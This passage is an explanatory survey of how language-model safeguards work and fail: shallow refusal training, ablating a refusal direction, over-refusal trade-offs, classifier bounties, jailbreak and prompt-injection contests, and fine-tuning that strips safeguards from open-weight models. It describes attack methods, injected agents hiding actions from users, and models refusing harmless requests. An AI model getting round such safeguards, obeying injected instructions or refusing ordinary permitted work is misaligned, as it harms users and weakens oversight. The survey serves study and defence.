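This makes the protection brittle. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. If training cuts the probability of the opening from 50% to 0.1% but leaves that of the rest at 90%, the total falls from 45% to 0.09%, which would look excellent in a test. But if anything gets the model past the opening, the chance that it continues is still 90%. When the chat version of Llama 2 had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42% of cases.

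Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than beginning to help and then stopping. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has few chances to penalise the text that would follow one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model's error on each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct word. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a 1% chance, the error is 4.6. Once the refusal is under way, the next word is much easier to predict. If the model gives that word a 90% chance, the error is only 0.1, which leaves training little to correct.

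They prove that if the model gives the next word a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-word probabilities, which helps determine how much training changes the model, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The gradient therefore approaches zero as the model becomes more certain. The proof assumes near certainty, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama base models levelled off at around 50%, so the proof explains why training concentrates on the opening but not exactly how much. The same tendency to continue what has begun can also keep an answer harmful if it turns harmful later, so protecting a longer opening isn't a complete solution.

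Training can also teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 3%, and from 57% to 4.5% when 40 harmful tokens were already in place. The model's win rate against a reference model in a helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged training to suppress unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including well into the answer.

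*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found the same weakness in every family of recent open-weight models it tested, and larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current safety training as shallow. Its remedy is to make the model assess the request before replying, so that the training mainly affects that assessment instead of the reply's opening words.

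### One direction inside the model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction, a particular pattern of change across the activations, that largely controlled whether the model refused.

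Without this direction, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and their other abilities barely changed. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This suggests that safety training works largely by adding a kind of switch. The finding matters most for open-weight models.

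Later work points to a more complex mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. According to *Minionese* (2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this internal sign of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues.

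Reasoning models differ more, because they write a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open reasoning models each produce several chains of thought for the same request, and several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed on whether to refuse much more often than answers from different chains. In a model that had learned from a larger model's reasoning, a small difference in the first sentence could determine whether it refused. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had gone through deliberative alignment, the decision formed more gradually. Removing a single direction still weakened refusals in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced their performance on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

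*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the two influences in one small reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused.

| What the researchers changed | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Activations only, with the original reasoning kept | 39% |
| Activations, with the reasoning removed | 70% |
| Activations, with new reasoning written under the change | 94% |
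| Reasoning only, with activations left alone | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse, since removing it raised the figure from 39% to 70%. But reasoning can also work against refusal, as the last two rows show. A tendency to refuse during reasoning also doesn't always carry through to the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that many poorly aligned reasoning models have a strong internal refusal signal while they think, but it drops sharply just before they answer.

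The single direction therefore describes refusal well in the chat models of 2024 but is too simple for reasoning models. All these experiments needed access to the weights, so they don't show how refusal works inside the leading hosted models.

### Refusing too much

A model should answer a woman who asks how to tell whether someone has secretly put a tracking app on her phone, but refuse a man who asks how to put one on his girlfriend's phone without her noticing. The two questions share most of their important words. Refusing the woman would be over-refusal, and it would leave someone who may be in danger without help.

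The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A common test, XSTest, measures it using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Most everyday requests don't resemble harmful ones, so the rate on XSTest is probably much higher than the rate ordinary users experience.

Many researchers count refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but reasoning models often refuse in other words. Yang and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand and found that a phrase search had caught only 36% of the refusals, while a model trained to judge safety had caught 84%. A phrase search can therefore make a model look both less safe and less prone to over-refusal than it is.

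Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.5. The woman's question scores 0.4 and the man's scores 0.6, so the model correctly answers her and refuses him. The man then rewords his question as a concern about his girlfriend's safety, and the score falls to 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch him, but the model would then refuse the woman too. Something similar may have happened to Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' test but also refused a harmless request framed as role-play.

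Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in three open models. They identified separate directions in the models' internal activations for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests too vague to answer. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests, until it refused nearly everything. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests, but it also eliminated most refusals of harmful ones.

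The trade-off is strict only if the model gets no better at telling requests apart. In the example, a model that interpreted the man's reworded question correctly might score it 0.7, so the threshold would not have to change. o1 probably reduced both errors at once this way, since it could reason about a request before deciding.

Even a model that understands requests better can't always tell harmful ones from harmless ones, because people with opposite intentions can send the same words. The man could ask how tracking apps avoid detection, which the woman might also want to know. A model that can only comply or refuse will give one of them the wrong response. A model trained to give safe completions can instead explain how to find and remove such an app without explaining how to hide one. In OpenAI's controlled test on 620 questions related to biological risks, safe completions matched refusal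 training on safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

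## How well do refusals and filters hold up when experts attack them?

A trained refusal comes from the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A company that hosts its model can add classifiers that check the request and the answer separately from the model. The attacker then needs wording that avoids a refusal, still produces a useful answer, and isn't flagged by the classifiers.

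In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much classifiers reduce harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude, using a sample of prompts from skilled testers. A version of Claude with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the normal version to about 14%. Adding a classifier for requests cut the figure to 2%, and adding another for answers cut it to 0.5%. The rate was probably low even without safety training because testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

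### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone obtain restricted ones. Anthropic turns the list into classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover every category on the list.
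2. Software translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model invents further attacks.
4. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all this material, plus a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

The input classifier reads the whole request. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if that estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears. When a new danger emerges, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

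### The bounty and the public demo

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

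The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. By that standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When answers had to be as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report contained more than five.

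The result was strong, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. It may have stopped many attacks simply by blocking so much. One apparent universal jailbreak in the test worked only because a software error let the system show up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was too few to rule out chance. The computing power needed rose by 23.7%.

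In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an eight-question demo. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another participant's jailbreak borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The demo was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated those in a real product as soon as it noticed a successful attack.

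The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the original bounty aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty results support him, since more than 30 reports contained a passably detailed answer to the easiest question and only four contained one to the hardest. Someone who needed a single missing fact therefore had a much better chance of getting help than someone who needed it from start to finish.

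### A cheaper and stronger successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that Anthropic had by January 2026, which addresses two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model disguise its answer. A classifier that saw only the request or only the answer could miss the connection.

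Disguising text to get past the safeguards also makes a model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. An attacker might therefore get past the safeguards and receive a wrong answer. But because the loss varied so much between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce capability less.

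The researchers first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate of serious flaws but raised computing costs by half. To reduce those costs, they then had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final version screens traffic with a linear probe, which multiplies each of Claude's internal activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Claude already calculates the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over recent tokens, so one alarming word isn't enough to trigger it. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The combination works better than two ordinary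 classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Extra computing, compared with the original design | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
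| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final version for about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found that flaw after 30 hours of work.

The new design is clearly cheaper to run, but it is less certain that it is more secure than the original. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious flaws. If flaws turn up independently, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the new design were no more secure. Testers outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

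Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% of traffic reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Anthropic rebuilt the original design for the new tests, the rebuilt version refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture accounts for only a small part of the fall.

### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

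The institute's best-known sign of progress is that the time experts needed to find a jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between two models, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The jailbreak found in 10 minutes got answers to 98% of the harmful requests, and the one that took more than 7 hours got answers to 89%. The later model's safeguards therefore made a jailbreak harder to find but did little to limit what it could do once found.

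The comparison covers only two models, one subject (biological misuse) and the institute's own experts, so it is not an industry average. The experts expect a novice would need far longer. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to get past safeguards is rising only for certain models and kinds of request. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, partly because blocking it interferes with fewer harmless uses. Even within one subject, protection could be uneven, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

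More capable models are only slightly, if at all, more resistant to attack. Across the models in a public contest, the institute found that a standard measure of scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to exploit if it can process a language or code that its classifier cannot. The institute concluded that resistance depends most on the developer's effort on safeguards.

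In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Later results fit that announcement. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. For Claude Fable 5, it developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team obtained hacking tips in what appears to be the same GPT-5.5 test. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but the six-hour result gives no sign that attacks on leading models now take days or weeks to start working.

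### Prompt injection

Classifiers for weapons and hacking look for dangerous subjects. A prompt injection may not mention any, since "forward this message" is a normal request to an assistant. In an injection, the request is harmful because it comes from a stranger instead of the user.

Models track that difference poorly. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely heavily on a text's style to identify its source. When the researchers rewrote malicious text in a different style without changing its meaning, its average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

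The largest published test is a contest that the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. All 22 models failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

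The organisers then selected the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single try triggered between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries triggered nearly all of them in most models. The newest models of 2025 did better. From similar figures, Bengio and colleagues estimate that attacks succeed within ten tries about half the time. That is progress, but an agent handling a company's email will receive many more than ten hostile messages.

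Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, with stricter rules. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

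If tries were independent, ten tries would give an attacker about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.5 and a 59% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred tries would raise the figure for Opus 4.5 to 39%. Contestants kept finding new attacks at a steady rate.

The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than real life, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack gradually.

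Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The newest detailed results for a leading model are those described earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, against which 0.1% to 57% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attacker.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Suppose a developer trains its classifiers on 1,000 published jailbreaks, then tests them on the same 1,000 and blocks 999, for a measured attack success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who sees the published prompts fail will try something else, and the test doesn't measure how the classifiers handle other attacks. The published jailbreaks also become easier to block over time, because developers patch the attacks that circulate most widely.

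*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows the size of the gap for three of Anthropic's models. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Automated search guided by the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

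The automated search succeeded against Fable 5 more than 100 times as often as the fixed attacks did, usually after one or two rounds of revision and with no human expert involved. Someone who ran only the fixed attacks would have concluded that the model was almost unbreakable.

The table also suggests that a newer model can be weaker than the one it replaces, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage also came partly from not responding to 44% of the search attempts. When it did respond, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

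In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The research group FAR.AI later tried combinations of known techniques and found none. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's test. But FAR.AI also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so it could easily have missed a jailbreak that still worked.

Fixed tests are still useful for tracking whether developers deal with known problems. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN knew of 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

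An adaptive test measures a defence more accurately, but only against the attackers who took part. A low attack success rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker was weak. For example, a stronger automated attacker raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57% on the same scenarios.

### False alarms, weaker models and vetted users

Developers can catch more attacks by making classifiers stricter, but stricter classifiers also block more legitimate requests. According to CNAS, Anthropic chose to accept this tradeoff for Fable 5.

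An average over all traffic doesn't show which kinds of requests are wrongly refused most often. Suppose one request in 100 concerns biology, and every false alarm falls on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that the system refused 5% of the biology requests. The evidence suggests that false alarms do fall more heavily on scientific requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

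Security researchers have a similar problem, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing software and attacking it. This overlap was central to the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies reported a jailbreak, and the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, so Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. Anthropic called the problem a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

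According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report and whom Willison quotes, Fable 5 refused to review some insecure code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its work into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work, and argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, the refusal was a false alarm and the supposed jailbreak was legitimate help. The government treated the same help as a threat to national security. A better classifier wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what it should block.

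One way Anthropic has tried to reduce the disruption from false alarms is to have an older, less capable model answer when a classifier flags certain requests to a Fable model. A programmer with an innocent question still gets help, while an attacker gets help from a weaker assistant. However, the older model may be easier to manipulate. Opus 4.8 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in the tests above, and every successful injection in Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8.

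The other way is to give vetted organisations access to the Mythos version. This helps a hospital laboratory or an established security firm more than an independent researcher, who may find it harder to prove good intentions. It also gives attackers more reason to steal approved users' accounts.

### Differences between developers

Some developers protect their models against jailbreaks much better than others. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026 with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random and another 500 from combinations chosen by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

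| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The experts hadn't tailored them to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The figures for the two strongest models are lower limits and apply only to someone who searches in this way.

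Newer versions were not always better. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse on the other subjects. This suggests that xAI, which makes Grok, improved its safeguards for biology without strengthening the rest.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that other developers could catch up, since every weakness was of a known type that already has defences. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment. The UK AI Security Institute also found large differences between companies. In one biological misuse comparison, its experts needed about 30 minutes to break one company's model and roughly ten times as long to break another's.

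Staff from the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also helped to test Chinese models by working on the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The contest included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Their attack success rates fell between the highest, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest, for Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers published 95 attacks selected because they worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models, so the number doesn't measure how much weaker Qwen is. The contest tested only resistance to injected instructions, not how readily the models help a user who wants to cause harm.

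### Do a few hours of expert work deter attackers?

One view is that a safeguard will stop nearly everyone if an expert needs seven hours to break it. Most people who might misuse a chatbot are not experts, and few would persist through hundreds of refusals. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable, so those who break through may get worse answers, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

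The opposing view is that only one person has to find a jailbreak, because once it is published anyone can copy it in minutes. CNAS recommends judging a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", or how many people could obtain or reproduce it. A method known to one sophisticated team is much less dangerous than a prompt anyone can paste into a chat window. CNAS would also consider how many subjects the jailbreak covers, whether it works on long agent tasks, and how dangerous the resulting help is.

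Companies that host their models can respond to attacks by banning accounts and patching weaknesses. Searching for a jailbreak takes many attempts, which makes it easier to detect. In the tests of Anthropic's successor system, people made an average of about 114 attempts an hour, or about 3,400 in 30 hours at that pace. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute adds that developers can look for attacks spreading online and pay people who report new ones.

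Patching removes much of the worry about published jailbreaks, because a company can see a public prompt as easily as an attacker can. But a patch that blocks only the exact wording is weak protection. Timm and colleagues rebuilt ideas from public jailbreaks in new forms, because they expected companies to have patched the originals. Hundreds of the rebuilt versions worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger safeguards therefore seem to stop whole families of attack and shorten the time a published jailbreak stays useful.

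Bans also have limits, because an attacker can spread attempts over several accounts or develop an attack on another company's model before using it on the target. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on others. None of these tests measured how often bans stop a real attacker.

The hardest attacker to stop is a skilled group that finds a jailbreak and keeps it private. Once the group has a working method, it may no longer trigger the alerts that would expose it. Needing hours or days of expert work is an obstacle, but it would hardly deter people who are prepared to spend months on an attack.

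## What protection is left when anyone can download the model?

Once a company releases a model's weights, an attacker can run the model without the classifiers, watermarking software and patches that the company could apply to a hosted model. The company also can't ban users or notice that one of them has made thousands of suspicious requests, because it never sees the requests.

The company can't take the model back either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that release permanently removes these options, since people can copy the files, pass them on and run them in private. A developer therefore has to find any dangerous ability before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed releasing the weights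 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Undoing refusals and unlearning

After release, the only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights. Refusal training is weak protection because it leaves the model's knowledge in place and a little fine-tuning can reverse it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, substantially undermined its safeguards. Customers fine-tuned that model through OpenAI, which could at least screen their examples, but nobody can screen the examples people use to fine-tune a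 downloaded model.

Newer models are also easy to alter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

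Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the results could be misleading. One unrestricted attack cut a model's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%, so the model might have answered any request but given little useful help.

Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals. A hospital that trained a model on its own letters could therefore damage the safeguards by accident.

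Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. If it worked, an attacker who stripped away the refusals would gain little. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. In one version of the test, they made a model unlearn the years of various 20th-century events. They then retrained it on four fifths of those facts and asked it about the rest.

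Knowing the date of one event shouldn't reveal the date of another, so any recovery on the remaining questions should come from knowledge still in the weights. The models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy. Some of that came from guessing, since the questions were multiple choice, but the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Bengio and colleagues cite later research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

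### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model so that the simulated attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

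Later tests were much less encouraging. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on such methods. Hossain and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 released by the inventors of several defences. The table includes TAR and CRL, which builds on the circuit breakers described earlier.

| Version of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Knowledge test score before tampering | Worst harmfulness score after tampering |
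|---|---|---|
| No added defence | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR helped a little, but it made the model much less capable before anyone had attacked it. About 8 percentage points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none of the defences reliably resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

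Some defences did better against a much weaker attack. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, so it might help against accidental damage or low-effort tampering. But according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that even the best last only several hundred.

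### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms linked to biological threats and passed any document with fewer than two, which cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training phase. In the second stage, a classifier selected which of the flagged documents to remove, so that ordinary biology could stay. One model used the classifier only in the final phase of training. Another used the first stage alone throughout, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

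The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, reading and common sense.

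The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid circuit breakers. Adding false information about biological threats to the training data did not help, and often raised the models' scores.

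O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, so collecting good material may be a much bigger obstacle than computing. Nobody yet knows how good the material would have to be.

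The *Deep Ignorance* models were also much weaker than leading ones, and answering factual questions isn't the same as helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic has tried filtering too, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving its useful abilities.

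### Protein models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, which developers typically release with open weights. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words. It can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful in biotechnology but might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

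Maiwald and colleagues, many of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect match in ranking. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for those proteins and barely changed it for others.

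The filter had more effect in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, but the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. One family of viruses accounted for most of the filter's effect, though, and the predictions for some other families hardly changed.

The protection was cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the protein sequences, but most of them are already public.

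Computing was cheap in both studies, so the security of a filtered model depends largely on how hard it is to get the missing data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They measured how well the models predict, and there is no accepted way yet to convert that into a level of danger.

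### What filtering can't remove

Filtering suits specialist facts because only a small share of documents contain them. A model that wasn't trained on an obscure laboratory result is unlikely to work it out from unrelated text. But a model can produce offensive text without such precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. A model may need some harmful text in its training data to learn to recognise and avoid it. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that this applies to behaviour and not to facts.

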